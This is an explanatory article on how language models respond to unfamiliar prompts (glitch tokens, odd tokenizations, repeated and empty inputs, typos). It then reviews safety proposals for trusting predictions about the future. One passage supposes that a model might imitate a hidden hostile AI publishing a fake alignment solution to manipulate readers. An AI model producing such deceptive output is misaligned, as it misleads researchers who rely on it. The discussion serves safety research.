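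Most of the additional tokens can't be untrained tokens. Li and colleagues found that their glitch tokens make up more than 2% of the text in widely used instruction datasets, far too much for tokens that models never see. One of their examples is a slur that GPT-4 declined to repeat. The 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 share a tokenizer and training data, so they should have nearly the same untrained tokens, but their lists of glitch tokens overlapped by only 34%. The broad definition mostly seems to catch familiar tokens whose spelling the model hasn't learned. A token reaches the network as a single embedding, so the network has to learn which letters it stands for.

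Newer models still have anomalous tokens. Land and Bartolo found that OpenAI's models before GPT-4o failed on many tokens that were untrained in open models with related tokenizers. GPT-4o has a new tokenizer with its own anomalous tokens, including some that seem to come from Chinese advertisements. Tang and colleagues cite user reports of such tokens in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

### Repairing a token by splitting it

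In October 2026, Tang and colleagues presented a repair that changes neither the model nor its tokenizer. A program watches for known glitch tokens and replaces each one with smaller tokens that spell the same text. To choose the replacement, it does the following for each glitch token in advance:

1. It lists the ways to build the string from tokens that pass all three tests.
2. It ranks them by how often their parts, and neighbouring pairs of parts, fail on additional test prompts.
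3. It tries up to eight of the best candidates in full prompts and picks the one that fixes the most failures at the least cost.
4. It accepts the winner only if it also passes a separate set of prompts.

After the repair, the model passed all three tasks for 85% of the glitch tokens on average. Accuracy on more practical tasks with these strings, such as answering questions about a name or completing code, rose from 45% to 68%.

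Evidently the model could already process these strings, so the obstacle was the single token and not something missing in the later layers. An earlier method that changes only the embeddings of the affected tokens also supports this explanation, since it fixed 58% of them in the same comparison.

But a successful split doesn't show that the token was untrained, because smaller tokens also make it easier to spell a word or count its letters. That would help with familiar tokens whose spelling the model hasn't learned. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, cutting ordinary text into single characters raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at counting letters from 66.5% to 73.5%. Tang and colleagues found that the repair fixed 82% of tokens that fail the repetition task. This result is more relevant because these tokens are closer to the original anomalous tokens.

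The fix rate also depends on which pieces replace the token. When Tang and colleagues used the two parts from which the tokenizer had built the token, the fix rate was only 38% to 44% in the three models where they tried this. The parts may themselves be untrained, as " TheNitrome" is in some models. Part of the 85% comes from trying several candidates. With only one candidate per token, the fix rate for Qwen3.8 27B was 72% instead of 87.5%. An experimenter could separate the two causes by repeating the test on OLMo and comparing the repairs of tokens that never occurred in training with those of common tokens that the model can't spell.

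### Prompts that end in the middle of a token

Even a prompt made entirely of familiar tokens can go wrong if it ends partway through a token. Suppose that after "The dog chased the", a base model gives " cat" a probability of 0.2 and all tokens that begin with " c" a total of 0.4 (invented numbers). If a user adds a space and the letter "c", the next letters should be "at" with probability 0.2/0.4 = 0.5.

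The tokenizer, however, turns the end of this prompt into the token " c". In training, "at" practically never followed that token, because the tokenizer had always encoded the whole word as the single token " cat". The model therefore gives "at" a probability close to zero. Zheng and colleagues note that many studies have found this failure and that it remains serious in leading models.

This failure has a different cause from the others in this section. The token " c" is well trained, and the loss determines what should follow it. The model has correctly learned that the token after " c" is usually something other than "at", but this prediction is wrong for text. Software can avoid the problem by removing the last token of the prompt and letting the model choose only among tokens that begin with the removed characters. DeepSeek-V3's developers tried to prevent one form of the problem by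 randomly splitting some tokens made of several punctuation marks during training, but they did not report how much this helped.

### Familiar text cut into unfamiliar tokens

If the unusual token splits come earlier in the prompt, post-trained models cope much better, while base models write misspelled text. But base models still recognise the words. When Zheng and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to repeat a word split into unusual tokens, the base version succeeded 91% of the time and the post-trained version 92%. Neither could tell such a word from a real misspelling. Given one of each, the base version picked out the misspelled word 48% of the time and the post-trained version 56%, where guessing gives 50%.

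The difference between base and post-trained models arises during instruction tuning. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a small base model, Llama 3.2 1B, in several ways and measured the share of common English words in its output. With the usual markers between instruction and response, the share was 79%. When they joined the two without any marker, it fell to 7%. When they kept the markers but used them to separate two halves of a single text, the share was 18%. The model apparently has to learn that its answer is a separate text that doesn't have to continue the prompt's style.

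An unfamiliar tokenization can improve a model's accuracy. Llama 3.1 groups the digits of a number in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right instead, as "1", "000" and "000", so that the groups in different numbers line up by place value. Accuracy in adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%, although the model had never seen numbers split this way.

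### Why one unfamiliar token does more harm than many unfamiliar cuts

Based on probability alone, unusual tokenizations should be a harder test than anomalous tokens, because the tokenizations have zero probability, while an anomalous token may have occurred a few times in the training data.

Which weights the training text has adjusted matters more. A network uses almost all of its weights for every prompt, but it uses a token's input embedding only when that token appears. The model therefore learns nothing from other text about row 43,453 of the embedding table, which belongs to " SolidGoldMagikarp". The row number doesn't indicate the token's spelling either. If the string is instead split into pieces such as " Solid" and "Gold", each piece has a well-trained embedding, and the network only has to combine them.

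Ordinary text gives models plenty of practice at combining word pieces, because tokenizers often split related words differently. GPT-2's tokenizer, for example, has a single token for " dictionary" but splits " dictionaries" into " diction" and "aries". Zheng and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that models learn how their tokens are spelled to connect such words. Typing errors and rare names provide similar practice.

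This practice has limits. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, performance fell as the pieces became smaller, and it fell more for the initially weaker models.

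## Observations of random, repeated and empty prompts

A prompt can be tokenized normally into well-trained tokens and still give a model almost no information about what text should follow. Examples are a list of random words and one word repeated many times. An empty prompt also gives the model little to condition on. In these cases, the model could give an average answer that ignores the prompt, copy the prompt's contents, or write a familiar kind of text.

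Random, repeated and empty prompts differ in how new they are. A long string of random tokens has almost certainly never occurred in any corpus, but an empty prompt isn't new, because every training document starts from one.

### The average answer

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of networks trained on eight datasets. The test inputs, such as rotated digits and noisy photographs, differed more and more from the training data. As they did, the predictions moved towards a constant close to the one that gives the lowest average training loss when a network ignores its input. For a classifier, this best constant prediction gives each label a probability equal to its share of the training data.

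They trace the drift to two properties of trained networks:

1. The weights respond mainly to a few directions that are typical of training inputs. An unfamiliar input produces activity that lies largely outside these directions, so its signal gets weaker from layer to layer.
2. Each layer also adds bias terms, which are constants that don't depend on the input. When the signal fades, the bias terms determine the output, and together they come close to the best constant answer.

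The drift has exceptions. In a network that estimates people's ages from photographs, blurring the faces moved the predictions towards the average, but adding speckled noise raised the estimated ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network detected the uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can therefore produce a strong but wrong signal if it resembles something the network has learned to detect.

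If a next-token predictor had to make the same prediction after every prompt, the best one would be each token's overall frequency in the training data. Trained on the three-sentence corpus with "I am Sam", it would give "I" a probability of 3/17. Text generated this way would be a jumble of common words and punctuation marks.

Only one of the eight datasets, Amazon reviews, consisted of text. To increase the difference from the training data, the researchers kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified. Networks tend to make less confident predictions on examples they misclassify, so this selection alone could have moved the predictions closer to the average.

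### Token frequencies in language models

Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, looked for the same default in language models with 0.4 to 405 billion parameters. In every model family they examined, they found a single direction of the prompt vector f(prompt) that makes the model's predictions reproduce the token frequencies of a large corpus. The prediction then splits into two factors:

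Q(next | prompt) ∝ frequency(next)^λ × fit(next, prompt)

λ measures how much weight the frequencies have. Suppose " the" is 10,000 times as frequent as " cathedral". With λ = 1, frequency gives " the" an advantage of 10,000 to 1. With λ = 0.5 the advantage is 100 to 1, and with λ = 0 there is none. A negative λ favours rare tokens.

In tests of base Llama models on 200 Wikipedia passages, λ was high at the start of a passage and fell quickly as the text went on. When the tokens were shuffled, λ stayed high throughout. When two unrelated articles were joined, it jumped at the join and then fell again. Larger models generally had a lower λ once they had plenty of context, and in the 70-billion-parameter model it was slightly negative.

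The join is better evidence of a default than the shuffled passage is. In a shuffled passage, the next token is a random draw from a collection of mostly common words, so predictions based on token frequencies are close to correct. A stricter test would draw tokens uniformly from the whole vocabulary. The correct prediction would then give every token the same probability, and a model that relied on frequencies would be wrong.

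Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that the base model Pythia 410M's less confident predictions tend to be closer to the distribution of token frequencies. Part of this correlation is automatic, because a prediction that puts nearly all its probability on one token can't be close to a distribution spread over thousands of tokens.

The mechanism differs from the one in image classifiers. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the bias terms in a language model's last layer hardly change during training, so the token frequencies must be stored elsewhere. In a model without these bias terms, if the prompt vector shrank to zero, every token would get the same score and so the same probability. To predict token frequencies, the network has to turn the prompt vector in a particular direction. Stolfo and colleagues found individual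 neurons that help do this. In the Pythia models, the direction was absent before training and appeared early in training. Language models thus seem to learn to give the average answer when they are uncertain, rather than producing it only because the signal has faded.

### Unfamiliar questions after fine-tuning

Post-training can replace this default with another. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), a follow-up to Kang and colleagues' work, examined fine-tuning examples about things the base model had learned nothing about. When the fine-tuned model was later given unfamiliar questions, its wrong answers tended to resemble the responses in those examples.

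Suppose the fine-tuning data includes questions about when obscure people were born, each answered with a year. The base model can't predict the correct years, so it can only learn to answer such questions with a plausible year, and it will do the same for people who don't appear in its training data. If the answers in the fine-tuning data are "I don't know", it learns to give that answer instead.

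Kang and colleagues had found a similar effect in image classifiers that could decline to answer. A correct label scored 1 point, a wrong one lost 4 and declining scored 0. With ten equally common labels, always choosing the same one scores an average of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points. A network trained to predict these points would therefore favour declining if it made the same predictions for every image, and it declined more often as the images became noisier. A standard classifier almost never declined, because declining was never the correct label in its training data.

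### Copying

If a random sequence repeats, a model can predict the second copy even if the sequence never appeared in training. Transformers do this with induction heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines these heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. When a token appears for the second time, an induction head raises the probability of the token that followed it the first time.

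*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains why this takes two layers. Take the prompt "moss kite seven lamp moss kite":

1. In the first layer, each position receives information about the token before it. The position of "seven" now also carries the information that "kite" came just before.
2. In the second layer, the head at the final "kite" finds the position that follows an earlier "kite", which is the one with "seven".
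3. The head raises the probability of "seven". Once the model has added "seven" to the text, the same steps give "lamp".

The rule doesn't depend on any particular token, so it works on strings that nobody has ever written. It is also short, so a simplicity bias would favour it, and it reduces training loss because names and phrases often recur within a document.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted artificial token sequences no better than chance when all of these heads were switched off. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse but still beat chance. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect.

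In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that models have heads that copy whole words by meaning, in addition to heads that copy tokens. With the token-copying heads switched off, models paraphrased passages that they would otherwise have repeated word for word. Nonsense has no meaning to paraphrase, so models need the token-copying heads to repeat it. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) shows, however, that ordinary models copy random sequences less accurately as the distance between the two copies grows, even within the length they were trained on.

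When Stolfo and colleagues gave the base model GPT-2 small the same 100 tokens of web text twice in a row, its loss and uncertainty fell sharply in the second copy, as expected. One neuron kept the uncertainty from falling further. Holding this neuron at its average value from the first copy reduced the model's uncertainty by up to 70%. The neuron makes correct predictions slightly worse but limits the loss when a confident prediction is wrong. This matters when a token recurs by chance, because an induction head will then promote the token that followed it earlier, even if there is no particular reason to expect that token again.

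### What models write from almost nothing

The training loss determines what a base model should write after an empty prompt. A perfect model would write a random document from its training distribution, so most of its output would be coherent text on the most common subjects.

Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, came close to this test with 16 post-trained models. They used 36 short prompts with no topic, such as "Actually," or a single punctuation mark, and left out the markers that normally frame a user's message. The models mostly wrote coherent text, with clear differences between families:

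- OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming in 27% of cases and mathematics in 25%.
- Llama models wrote literary text most often, in 9% of cases.
- DeepSeek models wrote religious text in 5% of cases, more than any other family.
- Qwen models often wrote multiple-choice exam questions.

These preferences probably reflect the training data, including the post-training data, but nobody can separate the effects of pretraining and post-training without also running the base models. With the usual markers in place, the models often asked what the user wanted to discuss.

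A model can produce coherent text even when its first prediction is an average that spreads probability over thousands of tokens, because the token drawn becomes part of the prompt. After "Once", " upon" is likely, and each further token narrows the subject. Within a sentence or two, the model has written the start of a familiar kind of document and is continuing it.

A model can also start copying its own output later in a sample. In 6.8% of Kwon and Zou's samples, the model repeated a phrase at least five times in a row, and more than 96% of these loops continued until the length limit. Each repetition gives an induction head another example of what comes next, which tends to make further repetition more likely.

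Hryszko (2026, *The Randomness Floor*) tried to measure how concentrated predictions are after empty, random and nonsense prompts. On a scale from 0, where all tokens are equally likely, to 1, where one token is certain, three large post-trained transformers averaged about 0.30, compared with 0.34 after ordinary text. But these are averages over some 500 generated tokens, so they mostly describe how the models continue their own output. The figures are also hard to believe. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a score of 0.30 corresponds to choosing evenly among about 3,800 tokens at each step, which would not produce readable text. The scores within a text had a standard deviation of 0.44, close to the maximum possible for such an average, so most positions must have scored near 0 or near 1. An error in recording the probabilities seems more likely than a model whose predictions alternate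 between nearly certain and nearly uniform.

### A single token repeated many times

Many models given a long run of one token eventually stop repeating it and write something unrelated, even though this should be the easiest text to continue, since copying is correct at every step. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) connects this failure to the way models treat the beginning of a text.

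Attention heads direct much of their attention to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. This lets a head avoid disrupting the computation when it has no useful information to add. The sink forms when an early layer marks the first token and a few neurons then greatly increase the size of its vector.

A model treats the end of a long run of one repeated token much like the start of a text. An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors from the positions it attends to. If those positions all hold the same token, the average is the same for one position as for a thousand. Any instruction before the run also has less influence as the run gets longer. Yona and colleagues prove that the network's representation of the last token approaches that of the same token standing alone.

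This would explain why the output resembles what models write from nearly empty prompts. The base model Pythia 12B, for example, switched from a repeated word to a fluent explanation of 3D printing. When the researchers held the responsible neuron at its normal value, a Llama model kept repeating the word as asked, and scores on standard benchmarks changed by less than 2 percentage points. The account still doesn't explain why some tokens don't cause the effect, or why a model writes one particular text and not another.

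Random tokens look stranger than a repeated token but disturb the attention sink much less. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the sink remains when the input is a random sequence, but disappears in Llama and Mistral models when the input is one repeated token.

### Typos in a model that had never seen any

Web text is full of typos, so they are hardly new to a large model. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, therefore trained a small base model with 25 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4 and presumably free of typos. The model read one character at a time, so a typo could not change how the tokenizer split the rest of a word.

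To trace the effect inside the network, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. They trained it on the same clean stories, then put one typo into each of a growing share of the words. The number of active features in the sixth of the model's eight layers rose almost linearly with that share. With a typo in every word, the number was nearly 30% higher than in clean text.

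They also combined two signs of unfamiliar input into a single score:

score = description error / typical error + Σ activation × log((1 − p) / p)

The description error is the part of the network's activity that the autoencoder fails to reproduce, and p is the share of training examples in which a feature is active. A feature active in half of the examples adds nothing to the score, while one active in 1% adds 4.6 times its activation. With typos in half the words, the average score was 569, compared with 528 for the clean text. With typos in 20% of words, the scores of altered and clean texts overlapped considerably, so a single score does not reliably detect mild changes.

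An earlier study, *From Noise to Narrative* (Suresh, Joseph and colleagues, 2025), found the same pattern in the base model Pythia 160M. Shuffling the words of a text activated up to 81 additional features on average, while shuffling it in 30-word blocks had a much smaller effect.

Both studies interpret the extra features as concepts that the model wrongly detects in the input. The counts alone don't show this, because the autoencoders learned to describe activity on normal text and may need more features to describe unusual activity. The 2025 study has better evidence from an image model. Features found from the model's activity on pure noise matched recognisable subjects in photographs, and artificially activating some of them made the model assign the corresponding label to unrelated images.

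Typos also lowered the scores of larger models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

| Model | No typos | Typos in 5% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.1% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 91.3% | 86.5% |

GPT-5-thinking-nano lost almost 5 points even though its written reasoning usually suggested that it had detected the typo. Raising the share of altered words from 5% to 75% lowered GPT-4o mini's score by only another 6 points, less than altering the first 5% did. Either a few typos cause most of the drop, or something else differed between the clean and altered tests.

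### Which default prevails and whether confidence falls

Models mostly copy when the prompt contains a clear repetition, unless the repetition is long enough to disrupt the network. Without a clear repetition, a base model's predictions tend towards token frequencies until the text provides more information. Familiar text emerges gradually as the model generates tokens and uses them as context. Post-training makes the model more likely to give the replies it learned for prompts that don't indicate what to say.

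A model's confidence appropriately falls when ordinary text suddenly changes subject, judging by the rise in λ, and rises when a random sequence repeats. Confidence is least reliable in generated text. A model may have very little confidence in its first word but soon write fluently about 3D printing, and a reader who sees only the words can't tell how many other subjects were almost as likely. The extra features inside the network might reveal an unfamiliar prompt when the wording doesn't, but Suresh and colleagues did not test whether the small model's confidence fell as the typos increased.

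Image classifiers are a poor guide to how language models respond to these prompts. A classifier makes only one prediction per input, so a drift towards the average shows up as low confidence. A language model predicts again after every token, and each token it generates becomes part of the input for the next prediction, so its later predictions can be confident even when the first was not.

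## Arguments about relying on answers to unprecedented prompts

Hardly anyone needs to rely on what a model writes after a string of random tokens. But if a model could accurately continue a research paper dated decades in the future, people could read today what researchers would otherwise take decades to find out.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines this idea at length. Its main example is research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend. A user would give the model the beginning of a document reporting successful research, and the model would write the rest.

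### The camera assumption

Hubinger and colleagues concede that the training objective alone gives no reason to trust a model's answers to unprecedented prompts, because a model trained to predict "could have arbitrary behavior off-distribution". The loss gives no weight to prompts that never occur in training. They therefore make the stronger assumption that the model predicts what a "camera" would record. The camera is the whole process that turns the world into training data, from people writing and websites publishing to a program collecting, filtering and tokenizing the pages.

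Such a model would handle a prompt in two steps:

1. It infers which states of the world would most probably lead the camera to record this text.
2. It predicts what the camera would record next in those states.

Under this assumption, a paper dated 2056 can have a definite continuation. The model would predict how the world might develop by then and write what authors would most likely publish. The date of a document is another fact to infer, and the training documents already come from many different years.

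The assumption doesn't guarantee that the continuation is true, because the camera records documents, not facts. Hubinger and colleagues borrow an example of a real camera watching a diamond in a vault. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen showing the diamond in front of the lens, the picture stays the same. A prompt that begins a paper about a cure is consistent with every world in which such a paper appears, including those in which the paper is wrong or fraudulent.

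### Six continuations of a paper from 2056

The assumption also leaves open what exactly the camera records. Suppose a model's training text ends in 2025, and the prompt is the top of a medical review dated March 2056, with the title "Thirty years of progress against Alzheimer's disease". Here are six hypotheses about this text, with an invented continuation for each:

| Hypothesis | Continuation |
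|---|---|
| The camera keeps recording, and the page is from 2056 | A forecast: "Treatment before the first symptoms has halved the number of new cases." |
| The camera stopped in 2025, and the date is a misprint | A review of the drugs available in 2025 |
| The camera stopped in 2025, and the page is fiction | "No child in the colony had ever heard the word dementia." |
| Someone wrote the page as a prompt for a language model | "Use a formal style and include at least three statistics." |
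| AI systems write most reviews by 2056 | Whatever such a system would write, which depends on its aims |
| The model wrote the page itself | Almost anything, because whatever the model writes next makes the prediction correct |

The training data contains no documents from 2056, so it can't settle which of these possibilities is right. Hubinger and colleagues discuss most of them. A reader would notice the instructions or the space colony, but might not be able to tell a sober piece of fiction from a forecast.

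They also ran informal tests on post-trained GPT-3.5 models. When they asked one model whether newspaper excerpts were authentic, it often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date. But it could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100. It also accepted a report of snow in New York dated July. They conclude, with little confidence, that GPT-3.5 treats text about the future as fiction. The answers are so erratic that the model may not have consistently followed any of the six hypotheses.

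Models trained only on old text would allow a better test. An experimenter could give talkie, whose training text ends in 1930, the top of a newspaper from 1950 and compare the continuation with real newspapers from that year. Talkie assigns lower probability to text about later events, which suggests that it would get many facts wrong, but the continuation could still show whether the model was forecasting.

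Hubinger and colleagues suggest two changes to training that could make a model more likely to forecast future text. Developers could train on documents in date order, so that the model always has to predict text newer than anything it has seen. However, the model would mostly practise predicting a very short time ahead, and a model that predicts the next day well may not predict the next thirty years well. Developers could also label every training document with its true date and web address. A user could then put a future date in the label, and the model would never have seen a false date there. The model might still treat the future date as the first labelling error.

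### Which condition a prompt expresses

Critics object that users can't tell which condition their prompt has set for the model's prediction. A user wants to specify a fact, such as "the author has solved the problem", but can only supply text that would be likely if that fact were true.

Hubinger and colleagues gave a post-trained GPT-3.5 model the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that there is no single solution. When they added "ARC Technical Report", which refers to a research organisation, before the title, the model wrote that the report presents a full solution, but then only outlined what the report would cover. The longer title made the model write as if a solution existed, but the researchers could not tell whether the text was the model's best attempt at one.

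A user who tried many prompts and kept the one with the best-looking output would be selecting for text that looks good to them, much as ordinary training on human ratings does. The user would then no longer know what the model is predicting, which is the supposed advantage of the method.

Hubinger and colleagues reply that users can add evidence until only one reading remains plausible. For example, the prompt could show that the paper was still online weeks later, that it didn't appear on April Fools' Day and that independent experts had confirmed its results. But every added detail makes the whole prompt less probable, which can favour a worse explanation.

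Suppose a model gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 to people solving a hard problem within a year. It also gives 1 in 1,000 to the existence of a hidden, hostile AI system that would publish a fake solution to manipulate readers (all figures here are invented). After a prompt that presents the solution, the odds are

(1/1,000) / (1/10,000) = 10 to 1

in favour of the hostile system, and the model will probably imitate its writing. If the probability of people succeeding were 1 in 100 instead, the odds would be 10 to 1 in favour of human authors. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that a prompt is unsafe once it is less probable than the existence of such a system. They note one mitigating possibility, which is that the model might instead infer a world where research is simply further along.

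A very general learner might model its data as possibly coming from a simulation, and predict what the simulation's operators would do next. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that any prompt can rule this out, because a simulation could contain the same prompt. They want a model that has learned one fixed, physical camera, and they expect that checking for this will require looking inside the network. Even under the camera assumption, then, the model's predictions still depend on inductive bias to select the right camera.

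### Prompts that describe a superhuman author

A user might also describe an author better than anyone who has ever lived, such as "a mathematician far beyond any human". Web text comes from people of very different abilities, and a network trained on it could learn how writing changes with ability and extend the trend beyond the best human. It could instead learn to imitate many separate kinds of author and might then fall back on the nearest familiar kind, which for this description is probably a character in a story or an advertisement.

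The imitation could also break down, much as the predictions of Yadlowsky and colleagues' networks did on sums of a linear function and a sine wave. The errors might not resemble any human researcher's, so a reader who expects the mistakes of a slightly cleverer colleague could look for the wrong ones.

Hubinger and colleagues would limit requests to work that some group of highly capable people could do in, say, five years, because the most probable author of anything more advanced is an AI system. They also recommend asking for no more than the model can deliver. To find that limit, a user would write a list of increasingly improbable conditions, measure how good the answers are for each, and stop when the answers no longer improve.

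This procedure requires someone to score the answers. A computer can check a formal proof, but nobody today can score a medical review from 2056. One co-author, replying to critics online, largely agreed with them about current models but expected developers to build more powerful predictors anyway. Defenders of such prompts also argue that larger models depend less on exact phrasing, though they base this on impressions from using GPT-3, not on measurements.

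### Staying close to text that could have existed

The simplest remedy is to ask for documents that someone could plausibly have written. For example, a user could ask for a particular researcher's notes from a good day, after a full night's sleep, rather than a paper from 2056. Hubinger and colleagues think a long series of such days could be very useful.

Feeding each output into the next prompt can produce a series that is very improbable as a whole. If each month of notes describes progress that has a 1 in 10 chance of happening, a year of notes built this way describes an event with a probability of 10⁻¹². Hubinger and colleagues therefore prefer separate runs that don't build on each other. Separate runs are also risky, because even if a bad answer is unlikely in each run, the chance of getting at least one grows with the number of runs.

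The remedy assumes that small changes to familiar text lead to small changes in the quality of the answer. The experiments only partly support this, since a single untrained token can disrupt an otherwise ordinary prompt, and accuracy on some artificial languages collapses when inputs are slightly longer than those in training. How far a prompt can safely move from the training text depends on which rule the network has learned, which the user doesn't know. A program could also use the network's activations to score how unfamiliar an input is, but such scores have not reliably detected mild changes.

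### Asking a person when hypotheses disagree

If several hypotheses fit the data, a program can compare their predictions and ask a person when they differ. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, give an exact method for a program that imitates a person:

1. Rank the hypotheses about the person's behaviour by their weight after the data so far.
2. Keep each hypothesis whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. The number α is a threshold that the developer chooses.
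3. For each possible action, take the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses gives it.
4. Act with these probabilities. They may add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability, let the person choose.

In the aⁿbⁿ example, suppose α is 0.05 and the weights are 8/9 for Balance and 1/9 for Stop, as they were under the simplicity prior. Stop's weight of about 0.11 is above 0.05, so the program keeps both.

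| Prompt | Balance | Stop | Lowest probabilities | Chance of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "aa" | "a" or "b", 1/2 each | "a" or "b", 1/2 each | "a" 1/2, "b" 1/2 | 0% |
| "aab" | "b" | "b" | "b" 1 | 0% |
| "bba" | "a" | end | 0 for every option | 100% |

If the second hypothesis were Restart, which gives "a" and "b" a probability of 1/2 each after "bba", the lowest probability for "a" would be 1/2. The program would then write "a" half the time and ask the rest of the time.

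When the person answers "a", Stop's weight falls to zero, which no amount of ordinary training text could have done. The method's great strength is that it turns an unprecedented prompt into a training example.

Cohen and colleagues tried the method on a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. The program started with about half a million hypotheses about the agent. Over roughly 12,000 requests, it queried the agent 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs.

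They also prove that the true hypothesis stays among the kept ones with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. For w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, that is 99%. As long as the true hypothesis is kept, the program's choices converge to the person's, and the program asks the person less and less often. But the proven limit on questions is far too loose to be useful, because with these values it allows the cubes of the probabilities of asking to add up to about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ for each available action.

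Choosing α is difficult because nobody knows w in advance. With α at 0.2, the program would drop Stop and write "a" after "bba" without asking. The true hypothesis must also be on the list, and Cohen and colleagues admit that this is often unrealistic.

With neural networks, a developer would more likely train several copies with different random seeds and consult a person when their outputs differ. This would have worked for McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT, whose answers varied widely on sentences with swapped nouns. It would have failed for Qin and colleagues' transformers, which all learned the linear rule for questions when the training data had no centre-embedded statements. These transformers would all produce the same wrong question about the newts, so no person would be consulted.

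Training more copies of a model can reveal a rule that only some runs learn by chance. If one run in ten learns the rule, a developer needs 29 runs for a 95% chance that at least one does. More copies don't expose a bias that every run shares, so a developer would have to vary the architecture, the training objective or the data to find it. Large language models are mostly transformers trained to predict much the same web text, so their agreement about a strange prompt is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent models would be.

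Asking a person also assumes that they know the answer. A person can decide how to continue "bba" but can't report what a medical review will contain in 2056. They can only decline or guess, and the program would learn to imitate that response.

### Probabilities of statements instead of continuations

In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that estimates how likely a statement is to be true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal account of its central part, the predictor. *The Case for Scientist AI*, an overview by Bengio's research organisation, LawZero, includes an example in which the input is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05.

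Before training, a program would label measurements, proofs and the results of computations as facts. It would turn everything else into a record that a certain source wrote certain words at a certain time. To explain why people wrote a claim, the predictor also has to estimate whether it is true.

This would separate two questions that a future-dated prompt combines. A user could ask for the probability that a review from 2056 reports a cure for Alzheimer's disease, or the probability that there will be a cure by then. The predictor would treat fiction about cures as evidence of what people write, so the fiction wouldn't lead it to answer in the style of a novel. The system would need another component to produce whole documents. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* describes a generator that a neutral estimator holds accountable. Such an estimator could assign a probability to each claim in a draft.

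The correct output for a statement y under a condition x is the Bayesian posterior, P(y | x, data), which combines a prior with all the data. Bengio and colleagues point out that the posterior has a unique value whenever the prior gives the condition and the data together a probability above zero. A broad enough prior therefore avoids the 0/0 that arises after "bba".

The unique value after "bba" still depends on the prior, so it may be wrong. With Balance and Stop weighted as before, an honest predictor would still give "a" a probability of 8/9 rather than near-certainty, so the user could see that another answer is possible. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the posterior can be wrong if the prior is bad or the data are insufficient.

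One argument for relying on a model's answers about the future assumes that every future event follows the same causal mechanism as some past event. This assumption is meant to exclude laws that change on a particular date, as in Goodman's "grue". It is reasonable for the chemistry of the brain, but less clearly so for medical publishing, where the past mechanism may itself depend on the year and someone still has to decide which past events a future one resembles.

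They also argue that the predictor will rarely be overconfident, for example by giving a probability above 0.95 to a statement whose posterior probability is below 0.9. With enough computation, the share of users' questions on which this happens approaches zero. But this result assumes that the predictor converges to the posterior on nearly all of those questions, and Bengio and colleagues note that a predictor with finite training may still be overconfident on rare ones. Unprecedented prompts are rare by definition, so the guarantee, like the training loss, is weakest for these prompts.

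The proposal remains largely untested. Bengio and colleagues describe what the sorting of the data must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm for it, and LawZero agrees that some assumptions need empirical tests. The system can also decline to answer, but it does so mainly when it predicts that the answer would cause harm. When the system lacks knowledge, Bengio and colleagues recommend wide safety margins, and abstention in critical uses if uncertainty is large.

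### A prior that people write down

If the answer to an unprecedented prompt depends on a prior, people could supply the prior themselves. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed a way to do this in *Learning the prior* (2020). The idea is to search for a text z, a set of notes about how the world works, that maximizes

log prior(z) + Σ log P(answer | question, z)

People judge how plausible the notes are, which gives the first term, and use the notes to predict the known answers in the training data, which gives the second. They then answer new questions using the best notes.

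People can't answer millions of questions this way, so a neural network learns to imitate them. Unlike in ordinary training, people also answer a random sample of the new questions. The network then only has to generalize to more questions of the same kind, and held-out examples can reveal its mistakes. Generalization from old questions to new ones depends on the notes, not on the network's inductive bias.

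For the review from 2056, the notes might include the assumptions that a future date calls for a forecast, that the biology of the disease will stay the same, and that a new drug takes about ten years to reach patients. Critics could dispute each one, which they can't do with a network's weights.

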